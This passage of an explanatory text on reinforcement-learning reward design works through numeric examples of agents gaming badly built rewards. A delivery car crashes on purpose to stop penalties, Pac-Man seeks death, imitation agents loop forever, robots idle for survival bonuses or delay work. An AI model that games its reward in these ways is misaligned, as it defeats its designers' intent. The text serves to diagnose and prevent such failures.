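One way to avoid the do-nothing optimum is to start the effort or smoothness term small and raise it as the agent improves, as designers can do with a crash penalty. Suppose a beginner in the delivery car changes its acceleration by 2 m/s² at every step. Its jerk is 20 m/s³, which adds 40 per step to the squared total. At w = 0.53, it loses 21 per step and gains 1 for driving at 10 m/s, so it would do much better by staying parked.

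The table shows the largest weight at which driving still scores higher than parking.

| Change in acceleration per step (m/s²) | Squared jerk per step × 0.1 s | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Each time the car's jerk halves, the designer can quadruple the weight on the jerk penalty. The designer can therefore base the weight's schedule on the car's measured jerk, much as a crash penalty's schedule can be based on the car's arrival rate.

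On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Ahn and colleagues' smoothing term lowered returns at full strength but raised them when phased in, which supports introducing a jerk penalty gradually. Their term acts on the training objective rather than the reward, so a jerk penalty may behave differently. Waiting too long to add the penalty may also be risky, since Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents fail to unlearn oscillations they pick up early in training.

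A designer can also start with a shorter planning horizon and gradually lengthen it. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that the pendulum's false optimum became more pronounced in longer episodes, and they suggest this is why the approach can help. They cite OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Its developers raised the discount factor during training.

### Limiting the actions instead

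Rothenhäusler and colleagues build comfort limits into the actions a car can choose, so the designer doesn't need to find a weight. The simplest version takes a fixed set of accelerations and steering rates and limits each one to the comfortable range. This works badly at high speed, because the sideways jerk from turning the wheel grows with the square of the speed. For a car with 2.7 m between its axles and a sideways jerk limit of 2 m/s³, the largest comfortable steering rate on a straight road is about 0.054 rad/s at 10 m/s but only 0.014 rad/s at 20 m/s. If the smallest turn in the set is 0.05 rad/s, all left turns become the same action at 20 m/s, as do all right turns.

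Their method instead redistributes the available actions across the comfortable range at every step, so the car keeps its fine control. On recorded traffic and a slalom course, cars using this method kept comfort violations below 1% and navigated better than cars with a clipped set of actions or direct control of jerk.

### When an emergency stop should override comfort

A car has to brake or swerve uncomfortably hard when no gentler manoeuvre would prevent a collision. At 10 m/s, a car that takes a second to reach a deceleration of 2 m/s² needs about 30 m to stop. One that reaches 8 m/s² in 0.2 s needs about 7 m. If a child runs into the road 15 m ahead, only the second car can stop in time.

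A squared jerk penalty can make that stop score lower than hitting the child. Applying the brakes adds 320 to the squared total, and the final jolt, when the deceleration drops to zero within one step, adds 640. At w = 0.53, the stop loses about 509 points. Suppose the car is 100 m from its destination and the simulator ends the episode on impact without counting the jerk of the crash. Hitting the child then loses 100 points of progress plus the crash penalty, so braking scores higher only if the crash penalty is above about 400. Several of the published penalties that Knox and colleagues examined were 100 or less.

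Abouelazm and colleagues warn that the penalties for hard braking in two of the papers they reviewed could conflict with safety. The conflict would disappear with a crash penalty in the millions, as it does when a fuel penalty is correctly weighted. nuPlan's scoring reduces the conflict by making comfort one term in a weighted average and at-fault collisions a multiplier on the score.

Capping the jerk penalty can bring back the original failure, in which the car scores better by lurching. If the penalty stops growing above 5 m/s³, the emergency stop loses only about 4 points. But a sudden start to 3 m/s² then loses 1.3 points, while a gentle one loses 4.8 because it takes ten steps.

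Suspending the comfort penalty only in emergencies avoids this, but the car must not be able to create its own emergencies. Otherwise, in the race, it could gain distance by approaching a visible obstacle at full speed and braking hard at the last moment without a penalty. The exemption should depend on when the hazard first became visible. At 10 m/s, it would cover hard braking for a child who appears 15 m ahead, but not for a queue of cars in view from 100 m away.

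## Self-termination, when ending the episode pays

Penalties for time, jerk and steering changes reduce the car's return for as long as it keeps driving. A crash stops them, so if the penalties still to come add up to more than the crash penalty, the agent gets a higher return by crashing on purpose, which is called self-termination.

In *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life*, Perez describes self-termination in a student project. The team rewarded Pac-Man for eating pellets and ghosts and punished it for being caught. They also punished it for living too long, because they wanted it to finish levels quickly. In the first test, Pac-Man sat still until a ghost came into view, then headed straight for it.

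### The quitting condition

Let V be the expected return from carrying on as well as possible, and P the terminal penalty for ending the episode now. Quitting pays when

V < −P

Suppose the delivery car loses 0.2 per step, earns 100 for arriving and loses 50 for crashing. A limiter holds it to 10 m/s, and it needs ten steps to leave the road and hit something. Without discounting, the returns are:

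- Drive to the destination: 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −100
- Crash after 10 steps: −0.2 × 10 − 50 = −52
- Stay parked: −0.2 per step, without end

Crashing gives the highest return because the step penalties for a full trip add up to 200, even though the arrival reward and crash penalty both look sensible. Driving would give a higher return if the designer made any one of three changes: raising the crash penalty above 98, raising the arrival reward above 148, or cutting the step penalty below about 0.15.

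The best choice also depends on how far the car has left to go. With N steps left, driving on is worth 100 − 0.2N, which is worse than the −50 for crashing when N is more than 750. A car that has covered more than 250 m therefore does better to finish the trip. A crash penalty that worked in tests on short routes can fail on longer ones. On a 2,000 m route, driving returns −300, so the penalty would have to exceed 298.

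Without the limiter, the same reward encourages speeding. At 20 m/s, the car's return is 0 if it arrives and −100 if it crashes halfway, so driving fast has a higher expected return than crashing immediately unless the crash risk is above 52%.

### Discounting can turn crashing into parking

The table shows the same three choices at different discount factors.

| Discount factor | Drive to the destination | Stay parked forever | Crash after 10 steps |
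|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | −100 | no lower limit | −52 |
| 0.999 | −90 | −200 | −51 |
| 0.99 | about −20 | −20 | −47 |

At γ = 0.99, an endless series of 0.2 penalties adds up to only 0.2/0.01 = 20, so avoiding them isn't worth a crash. But discounting also shrinks the reward for arriving to 0.004 at the start. Driving beats parking by only about 0.005, which is too little for a noisy learner to detect. A risk of about 1 in 5,000 of crashing in the first second makes parking the better choice, so the likely failure is now a car that stands still.

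If the only per-step reward is a penalty of c, a terminal penalty above c/(1 − γ) rules out self-termination on a route of any length. For c = 0.2, that threshold is 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999. If a designer raises the discount factor to give the arrival reward more weight but leaves the terminal penalty unchanged, the car may therefore learn to crash to end the episode.

### When only a beginner gains by quitting

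Suppose the designer cuts the step penalty to 0.05. Driving to the destination now returns 50 and crashing after ten steps returns −50.5, so the best policy is to drive. But a beginner that usually crashes halfway loses 75 each time. If it arrives with probability p, its expected return is

50p − 75(1 − p) = 125p − 75

This is below −50.5 unless p is at least 0.196, so a car that arrives on fewer than about one trip in five would get more reward on average by crashing at once.

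Training can push the car toward crashing early before it has ever reached its destination. A crash after 100 steps returns −55 and one after 500 steps returns −75, so a policy-gradient method makes the actions in the shorter attempt more likely. As the car gets better at crashing early, it explores less of the road and is less likely to discover that arriving gives a higher return.

A designer can distinguish this from a wrong reward by calculating a competent driver's return. If that return is higher than the return from a quick crash, the reward ranks the two correctly and the designer can change the training, for example by starting the car close to its destination. If it isn't, easier training only postpones the failure. With the original penalty of 0.2, a car that starts 500 m from its destination earns 0 for driving there, so it learns to drive. When it has to start from 1,000 m, crashing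 again earns more. Perez gives no reward values for Pac-Man, so the story could illustrate either problem.

Hämäläinen and colleagues found a pitfall for beginners in their pendulum task, where the episode ended if the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115°) from upright. When the agent was minimising costs, balancing remained an optimum, but early termination created a local optimum in which the motor pushed the pendulum over to avoid further costs. They argue that earlier work had not warned strongly enough about combining early termination with negative rewards.

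### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant k to the reward at each step changes the undiscounted return of a T-step episode by kT. If every episode has the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If the policy can affect the length, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

In this example, the delivery car has a real deadline of 3,000 steps, after which the episode ends without a crash penalty. The rewards in the table are the original reward plus a constant at each step.

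| Constant added | Reward per step | Drive at once | Crash after 10 steps | Park until the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −100 | −52 | −600 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 200 | −49 | 300 |

Each of the three choices scores highest in one row. In the last row, the car can score even higher by parking for 2,000 steps and then driving, so that it arrives exactly at the deadline and earns 400.

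The constant k changes the ranking because a car stops receiving it when its episode ends. If the simulator kept adding k for a wrecked or delivered car until step 3,000, every total would rise by 3,000k and the ranking would not change.

### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a theoretical version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but cannot itself be computed. The probabilities that AIXI's model assigns to possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximising its expected return treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

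They then consider an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value other than 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. This is because death has a value of 0, which is worse than a positive future and better than a negative one. Moving the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 shifts every reward except the one for death, which stays at 0.

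Non-negative rewards guarantee only that an agent can't gain from an action that is certain to end the episode. Under a progress reward, the fast driver in the race never receives a negative reward, but it still gains by risking a crash.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to a world with no danger and one with a 5% chance of death at every step. After surviving 100 steps, it considers the safe world about 170 times as likely, even if the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, along the path it takes, shrinks towards 0 whatever the true risk. It may still believe that a different action, such as jumping off a cliff it has always avoided, would kill it. The delivery car, by contrast, can learn from its crashes because training restarts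 it after each one.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. The agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to end its existence.

### Imitation learning and the sign of the reward

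Imitation learning trains an agent from examples of expert behaviour, which seems to avoid the problem of writing a reward. But in generative adversarial imitation learning, a common method, a second network called the discriminator produces one. It estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent earns more for actions that look expert. The designer still has to choose a formula for turning D into a reward:

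- Positive reward: −log(1 − D)
- Negative reward: log D
- Neutral reward: log D − log(1 − D)

All three rewards increase with D, so each is higher for an action that looks more expert, but they differ in whether a longer episode raises the total reward. When D is 0.5, the positive reward gives 0.69 per step, the negative reward gives −0.69 and the neutral reward gives 0.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show how the positive reward can stop an agent from finishing its task. They imagine a perfect discriminator that gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. An expert finishes in p steps. Another agent copies the expert until the last step, then alternates between wrong and right actions forever. The expert's final action adds γ^(p−1)R to its return. The looping agent gives this up but collects

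γ^p R + γ^(p+2) R + γ^(p+4) R + … = γ^p R / (1 − γ²)

Looping gives a higher return than finishing when γ/(1 − γ²) is greater than 1, which is true for any discount factor γ above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the return from looping is almost 50 times that from finishing.

With a neutral reward, the perfect discriminator gives −R for a wrong action, so the right action that follows it in the loop no longer makes up for it. The loop's total reward is negative, so finishing is better. An agent that copies the expert and then ends the episode with a wrong action also scores less than the expert.

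Jena and colleagues tested the formulas on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three tasks can also end in failure. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives the success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes from each.

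| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned terminal reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with the positive reward kept going until the time limit in every task. The constant reward of −0.69 contains no information about the expert, yet agents trained with it solved the Empty task every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. The minimum-time reward of −1 per step works well for the same reason when only the goal ends the episode. Success on such a task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert.

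In GoToDoor, the agent with the constant reward went to the nearest door. In their discussion, Jena and colleagues put its success rate at 25%, the chance that the nearest door is red, but their table lists 38%.

The learned terminal reward comes from an earlier method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which estimates a reward for the state after termination instead of leaving it at 0. Jena and colleagues argue that this learned reward does poorly in the last three tasks because it treats all endings alike. They tested their own version of the method with a different training algorithm, so the original might do better.

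The positive reward clearly fails. It is less certain that the neutral reward is better than the negative one, because there were only three training runs and the success rates varied widely. The theoretical argument also assumes a perfect discriminator. Early in training, a real discriminator may classify almost everything the agent does as non-expert. The neutral reward is then negative at nearly every step, and the agent could again gain by ending the episode.

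### Charging for the penalties avoided

The most direct fix is a terminal penalty at least as large as the negative reward the agent avoids by quitting. A fixed penalty has to be large enough for the worst case, a crash at the start of the longest route. A penalty that depends on the time left can match the avoided amount more closely.

With the 3,000-step deadline, the reward function could penalize a crash after t steps by 50 plus 0.2 for each of the remaining 3,000 − t steps. The car's total is then −650 whenever it crashes, so it gains nothing by crashing early. Parking until the deadline totals −600, and driving to the destination totals −100. With discounting and no deadline, an extra penalty of c/(1 − γ) at the crash has the same effect, where c is the penalty per step.

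The termination penalty should apply to crashes but not to arrivals, since the designer wants the car to save time by arriving. If an agent can end the episode in several bad ways, the penalty should apply to all of them. In GoToDoor, for example, opening a wrong door isn't a crash, but it also ends the episode and stops the time penalties.

As with any crash penalty, too large a terminal penalty keeps a beginner parked. With the charge based on time left, setting off beats parking if

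−100p − 650(1 − p) > −600

which means the car must arrive on more than 9% of its trips. With a flat penalty of 1,000, a crash halfway returns −1,100, and the car would have to arrive on more than half of its trips. Charging only for the cost avoided, plus a modest amount for the crash, leaves a beginner more reason to practise, and the designer can raise the amount for the crash later.

### Survival bonuses

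A survival bonus rewards the agent for each step without failure. In the delivery task, a bonus of 0.2 cancels the step penalty of 0.2 and makes driving the best of the three choices. With a bonus of 0.3, the agent gains reward by waiting.

*Learning to Locomote* tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The rest of the reward encouraged forward speed and penalised effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. The test scores excluded the bonus to make the comparison fair. The default bonus of 1 gave much better results than the other two. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and a basic gait was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

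A large bonus can keep a robot from learning to walk. Suppose a robot earns a bonus of b per step until it falls, plus v per step for its speed when it walks. If it walks but falls halfway through an episode of T steps, it earns (v + b)T/2, while standing still throughout earns bT. Walking earns more only if v is greater than b. A robot that can walk without falling earns more than one that stands, whatever the bonus, but a beginner may never learn to do so.

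The choice of actions can make standing even easier to learn. If the policy outputs target joint angles rather than motor forces, it can hold the robot upright by outputting the same angles at every step. *Learning to Locomote* reports that this made Walker2D especially likely to get stuck standing still. Training began with a wider range of starting poses, then returned to the usual narrow range once Walker2D had learned a basic gait.

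Pardo and colleagues saw similar idling in Hopper, the one-legged robot. Agents trained without discounting and with no information about the time left learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

Survival bonuses are still used. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) train humanoid robots to follow steering commands while walking like people. In the first stage of training, the episode ends early if the robot strays too far from a recorded human movement. The robot receives a constant survival reward at every step, along with rewards for matching the movement and terms that encourage smooth motion. Zhang and colleagues say the survival reward discourages premature termination, and they keep it when they later train the robots on new commands.

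### Making every reward non-negative

A designer can also turn costs into positive rewards, so that each extra step is worth something. Hämäläinen and colleagues replaced the pendulum's cost at each step with

exp(−α²) + w exp(−τ²)

where α, τ and w are again the angle, the torque and the weight on effort. Both terms are always positive, so the agent can't gain by pushing the pendulum over to end the episode. Adding a termination penalty or a survival bonus to the original costs also helped, but each needs a suitable size. Hämäläinen and colleagues therefore suggest positive rewards with early termination as a good default.

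The early termination matters because positive rewards can make idling attractive. With w = 1, a pendulum balanced upright with no torque earns 2 per step, while one hanging down with no torque earns almost exactly 1, because the second term rewards low effort whether or not the pendulum is balanced. Ending the episode when the pendulum falls stops it from collecting that reward. When Hämäläinen and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, they similarly ended the episode if any body part other than its feet touched the ground, and this removed local optima.

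Exponential rewards can also slow learning. In the pendulum tests, a search for the best sequence of actions progressed more slowly with them than with squared costs. An exponential reward never falls below 0 at any step, which limits the penalty for brief large errors and lets the agent neglect some terms in favour of others.

Positive rewards at each step suit balancing and walking, where the agent should keep going for as long as possible, but not a delivery, because arriving ends the episode and stops the rewards. The designer would have to make the reward for arriving larger than the total the car could collect by circling the block. The looping imitation agents would likewise have needed a large reward for finishing.

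A cruder option is to clip the reward, replacing any negative total for a step with 0. The original delivery reward then gives 0 for an ordinary step and 100 for arrival, so the agent gains nothing by crashing early. But the crash penalty also becomes 0 unless the designer adds it after the clipping. The dense penalties disappear too, so the reward becomes sparse and an untrained agent gets the same return for parking, weaving and crashing.

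Like a cap on the jerk penalty, clipping can also weaken the penalty for rough driving. Suppose the car earns 1 per step for progress and loses 30 for one violent jolt. Clipping raises that step's total from −29 to 0, so the car loses only the 1 point it earned for progress. A car that spread the same penalty over 60 steps would lose 0.5 on each, for the full 30.

### Time limits that look like an exit

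A training time limit can also look like a way to escape penalties. Suppose the delivery car's training episodes stop after 200 steps and the code wrongly treats the cutoff as a termination. Under the original reward, a parked car appears to return −40, which beats the −52 for crashing. A car that drives well is still 800 m from its destination at the cutoff, so it also appears to return −40, and training doesn't favor driving over parking.

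If the code treats the limit as a cutoff, it counts the rewards beyond step 200. The driver's correct total is −100, and the parked car's penalties continue without end. Reaching the limit no longer appears to stop the penalties, but crashing still returns −52 and is now the best choice. Handling cutoffs correctly lets the agent learn the true consequences of the reward function, but it does not fix a reward that favours crashing.

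Pardo and colleagues tested the effect of this error in a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. The agent learned from a store of past experience, and its performance fell quickly as the store grew if the method treated time-outs as terminations. Treating them as cutoffs made learning much faster, and the size of the store then made almost no difference. *Learning to Locomote* also found large improvements from handling cutoffs correctly, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

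When the time limit is part of the task, reaching it does end the penalties. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After the jump, it is trapped and loses 1 at every further step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't see the time left can't learn this policy, so its best option is never to jump.

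They also built a grid world with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and a real limit of three steps. An agent that could see the time left stayed put when it couldn't reach a goal in time. An agent without that information headed for the nearest goal anyway and was penalized for the wasted moves. A third agent, which treated the limit as an interruption rather than part of the task, learned to head for the larger goal however far away it was. That policy is right if the task has no time limit, but under a real limit the agent wastes moves on a goal it can't reach in time.

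### Putting penalties off until later

An agent can also reduce its penalties by delaying them. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a target 1 to 5 m away. Each episode lasted 6 s, and the robot earned its main reward only during the last second, based on how close it was to the target. It lost reward throughout the episode for collisions, motor effort and abrupt movements, and it lost more when it walked.

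The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run. Its main reward came at the same time no matter when it set off, and discounting made later walking penalties count for less.

The delivery car would do the same if it earned its reward for being at the destination at the 3,000-step deadline and lost 0.1 for each step of driving. Without discounting, the penalties for the 1,000-step drive total 100 whenever it begins. At γ = 0.999, they total 63 if the car leaves at once and only 8.5 if it waits 2,000 steps. Waiting doesn't shorten the drive, and it leaves no time to deal with a delay.

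Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1, before weighting, whenever the robot moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from its target, so it could still wait at the target without penalty. For the delivery car, a similar penalty of more than about 0.063 per step of waiting would make leaving at once the better choice. However, an agent can avoid this kind of penalty and still stall by creeping along just above the speed threshold. The penalties for movement discourage creeping, but those for the walk to the target also count for less when the agent delays it.

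If the reward window at the end of the episode was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the episode then ended, but a real robot would have crashed. A full second of reward gave it a reason to stop in a stable position. Rudin and colleagues treated reaching the 6 s limit as a termination because the limit was part of the task and the robot could observe the time left. This also made training more stable.

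## Setting the weights of a combined reward

Each repair so far adds a term to the reward, and most designers combine the terms in a weighted sum:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures something about the step, such as metres gained or squared jerk, and each w is the weight the designer gives it. The agent learns only from the total, so a term that worked on its own can fail when combined with another.

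### Repairs that undo each other

Suppose the delivery car earns 1 per metre and loses 100 for a crash, and the designer reuses the race's weight of 0.53 on squared jerk. The task has a real deadline of 3,000 steps. A competent driver holds a steady 10 m/s. A beginner averages the same speed but changes its acceleration by 0.5 m/s² at every step, so it earns 1 per step for progress and loses 1.3 for jerk.

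| Terms in the reward | Steady drive | Jerky drive | Jerky crash after 10 steps | Park until the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, crash and jerk | 1,000 | −325 | −103 | 0 |
| The same, plus a step penalty of 0.2 | 800 | −525 | −105 | −600 |
| Both of these, plus a survival bonus of 0.5 | 1,300 | −25 | −100 | 900 |

With the first reward, the jerk term makes the beginner's total negative, so the beginner does best by staying parked. The designer adds a step penalty to get it moving, but crashing early then becomes its best choice. A survival bonus removes the reason to crash but makes parking worth 900. Even the competent driver can now earn 1,900 by parking for 2,000 steps before it sets off.

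The trouble began with the copied jerk weight. In the race, each lost second means 10 m less progress, or 10 fewer points, and at that rate a jerk weight of 0.53 makes it best to build up acceleration over one second. On the delivery route, a lost second has no effect on the total under the first reward, subtracts 2 points under the second, and adds 3 under the third. The right jerk weight depends on how much a lost second changes the total, so the designer has to recalculate it whenever that amount changes.

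### A combined reward for the delivery car

The following reward sets the price of a second at 1 point, a tenth of its price in the race, so the jerk weight also falls to a tenth:

- 1 for each metre gained along the route, and −1 for each metre lost
- −0.1 per step
- −2,000,000 for a crash
- minus the square of the change in steering angle, in radians
- −0.053 × squared jerk × 0.1 s
- −1 for each lane change

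There is no survival bonus. With a progress reward alone, driving and parking would earn the same total reward at one crash per 2,000 km, which is still far more often than ordinary drivers crash. The table leaves out discounting and the small penalties for ordinary cornering.

| Behaviour | Progress | Time | Steering, lanes and jerk | Crash | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean arrival at 10 m/s | 1,000 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
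| Slow weaving into the next lane and back every 10 s | 1,000 | −100 | −20 | 0 | 880 |
| Rapid weaving, 0.1 rad left and right at every step | 1,000 | −100 | −40 | 0 | 860 |
| One emergency stop for a child, then arrival | 1,000 | −103 | −52 | 0 | 845 |
| Circling the block until the deadline | 0 | −300 | 0 | 0 | −300 |
| Parking until the deadline | 0 | −300 | 0 | 0 | −300 |
| Late crash, at 900 m | 900 | −90 | 0 | −2,000,000 | −1,999,190 |
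| Early crash, at 10 m | 10 | −1 | 0 | −2,000,000 | −1,999,991 |

Every completed trip scores higher than parking, and parking scores higher than either crash. The emergency stop scores lower than rapid weaving, but the car's only alternative to stopping is hitting the child, which scores about two million points lower than stopping. Braking just as hard for a red light the car had seen in good time would score about 48 points lower than a gentle stop.

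The lane-change penalty is meant to lower the score of the slow weaver, which would otherwise score within half a point of the clean driver. It hardly discourages evasive moves, because the crash penalty is so much larger that changing lanes is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 2 million.

The terms still affect one another. Parking now incurs a penalty of 300, which makes driving worthwhile at a higher crash risk. If crashes happen halfway along the route, driving and parking break even at about 1,670 km per crash instead of 2,000, and the crash penalty would have to rise to about 2.4 million to restore the 2,000 km threshold. Discounting lowers the threshold much further. At γ = 0.99, with returns calculated from the start of the route, driving breaks even at only about 130 successful trips per crash.

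These weights also suit only a driver that is already competent. A beginner that reaches its destination on one trip in ten gets more reward by parking unless the crash penalty is below about 880, so the designer would still have to phase in the crash and jerk weights.

### Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1

Penalties in the millions make a neural network harder to train, because one crash can outweigh the effect of thousands of ordinary steps. A common shortcut, especially for Atari games, is to clip the reward at each step to between −1 and 1.

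For the delivery car, this leaves the clean arrival's score at 900, since none of its steps exceeds the limits. But the crash penalty shrinks from 2,000,000 to 1. A crash at 900 m now scores about 808 and a crash at 10 m about 7, while parking still scores −300, so even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

Dividing every reward by 2 million would also reduce the crash penalty to 1 without changing the ranking of policies. But a metre of progress would then earn 0.0000005, which a noisy learner could hardly detect.

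The Atari game Pitfall shows how much the balance between large and small rewards can matter. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, while many actions bring small negative rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start, and none scored above 0.

The maximum score is 112,000, so the average positive reward is 3,500 points. Suppose a mishap loses the player 1 point. Under the game's scoring, an average treasure makes up for 3,500 mishaps. After clipping, it makes up for only one, so a route with two mishaps per treasure scores less than standing still.

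Ecoffet and colleagues attribute these agents' idleness to rare positive rewards and frequent negative ones, so clipping may not be the cause. An agent that never finds a treasure can't learn its value. The researchers' method stores promising places and returns to them before exploring further. With some built-in knowledge of the game, it averaged almost 60,000 points.

They also describe how a sensible extra term can stop exploration altogether. A robot that searches for disaster survivors might lose reward for damaging itself. Early in training, it is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone, so it may learn not to search.

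### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues turn their study of driving rewards into eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing one of the last four is a warning. Applied to the delivery car, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Separate the hints from the outcomes. The customer wants the car to arrive, so the reward per metre is only a hint. A car that stops 10 m short and waits for the deadline still earns 690. A safer version would pay 1,000 on arrival and use the distance covered as a potential that drops to 0 whenever the episode ends.
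2. Compare trips that people would rank the same way, as in the table of returns.
3. Calculate the indifference point and compare it with the risk people would accept. Here it is about 1,670 km per crash, far below the standard of ordinary human drivers.
4. After training, look for repeated bad behaviour. Take a recorded trip, change only the bad part, and calculate both returns. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.
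5. Look for missing outcomes. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on the outside world. The delivery reward covers the first three and part of the passenger's experience. It has no penalty for running a red light, so saving 30 s that way is worthwhile if it adds less than about 1 in 67,000 to the risk of a crash.
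6. Look for outcomes that the reward counts twice. A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both include damage to the car, for example. If the delivery car's jerk term also covered sideways jerk, rapid weaving would lose about 29 per step for jerk and 0.04 for steering, so the designer could drop the steering term.
7. Ask where each weight came from. A weight that someone adjusted until the agent learned well may not describe the task.
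8. Write down the reward function, termination conditions, discount factor and step length. Leaving out the discount factor would hide the difference between 1,670 and 130 trips per crash.

The checks need little more than arithmetic, but the designer has to think of the right trips to compare. Without the slow weaver in the table, the designer would not have seen that a lane-change penalty was needed.

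### Tuning by trial and error

Few designers calculate their weights this way. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues started with a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues object that tuning the reward changes the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. The reward may overfit, working under the conditions of the tuning runs but failing elsewhere. They suspect, for example, that designers tune with short training runs and then train the final agent for longer.

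In the race example, a crash penalty of 1,000 deters a driver from going fast if speed makes it crash in half its races, as it might after a short training run. If longer training cuts that crash risk to 20%, the same penalty no longer deters it.

Tuning can also distort comparisons between learning algorithms, because the reward favours the algorithm used during tuning. Booth, Knox and colleagues later wrote about these problems, including overfitting and invalid task specifications, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Shi and Knox cite that paper in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) as evidence that even experienced practitioners run into these problems.

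Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune a shaping reward they have defined separately, since it is part of the learning method. They may also change the main reward if they learn something about what they want by watching an agent, for example that slow weaving matters.

Tuning the weights also requires a task metric, which can be incomplete too. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who intervenes early may prevent collisions but make this figure worse, so a company that tuned on the figure alone could choose the wrong weights.

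### Asking people to compare trips

Shi and Knox propose fitting the weights to people's preferences instead. The designer first lists the objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, which the designer can measure as trip duration.

The designer then draws a graph of which measurements affect which others. A measurement counts as covered if the reward includes it or covers all its direct causes. An algorithm finds the smallest set of measurements that covers everything the designer wants, which reduces double counting.

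The last step finds the weights by asking someone to choose between two invented trips. If the person prefers trip A to trip B, the weights must satisfy

w₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + … + wₙ(xₙᴬ − xₙᴮ) ≥ 0

Each answer rules out part of the remaining range, and the method picks questions that cut it roughly in half.

Suppose each second subtracts 1 point from the reward and only the jerk weight w is unknown. Trip A takes 100 s with a total squared jerk of 90, and trip B takes 110 s with a total of 9. A passenger who prefers B accepts 10 more seconds to avoid 81 units of squared jerk, so w is at least 10/81, or about 0.12. If the same passenger prefers trip A to a 130 s trip as smooth as trip B, w is at most 30/81, or about 0.37. Ten questions that each halve the range would narrow it about a thousandfold.

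With n weights, the number of questions grows roughly as n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial range and ε is the error the designer will accept. This bound comes from existing optimisation theory. Shi and Knox report no experiments with people.

People may find some of the questions hard to answer. To set the delivery car's crash penalty, the designer would have to ask whether a crash is worse than arriving 2 million seconds (about 23 days) late. A mistaken answer could also rule out the right weights permanently, because the method includes no questions whose answers could contradict earlier ones.

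The choice of measurements matters too. Shi and Knox's driving example uses peak acceleration or jerk to measure collision avoidance. A car that braked hard to avoid hitting a child could then score worse than one that knocked someone over at low speed.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing rewards in money so that a designer can compare the weights with prices outside the task. If each point in the delivery reward is worth one cent, the trip is worth $10, the passenger's time is worth $36 an hour, and a crash costs $20,000. The first two values are plausible, but the crash penalty is far too low for an accident that could kill someone.

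### Automating trial and error

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to do the tuning. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then shows the model how each term's value changed during training, and the model uses this to write the next batch.

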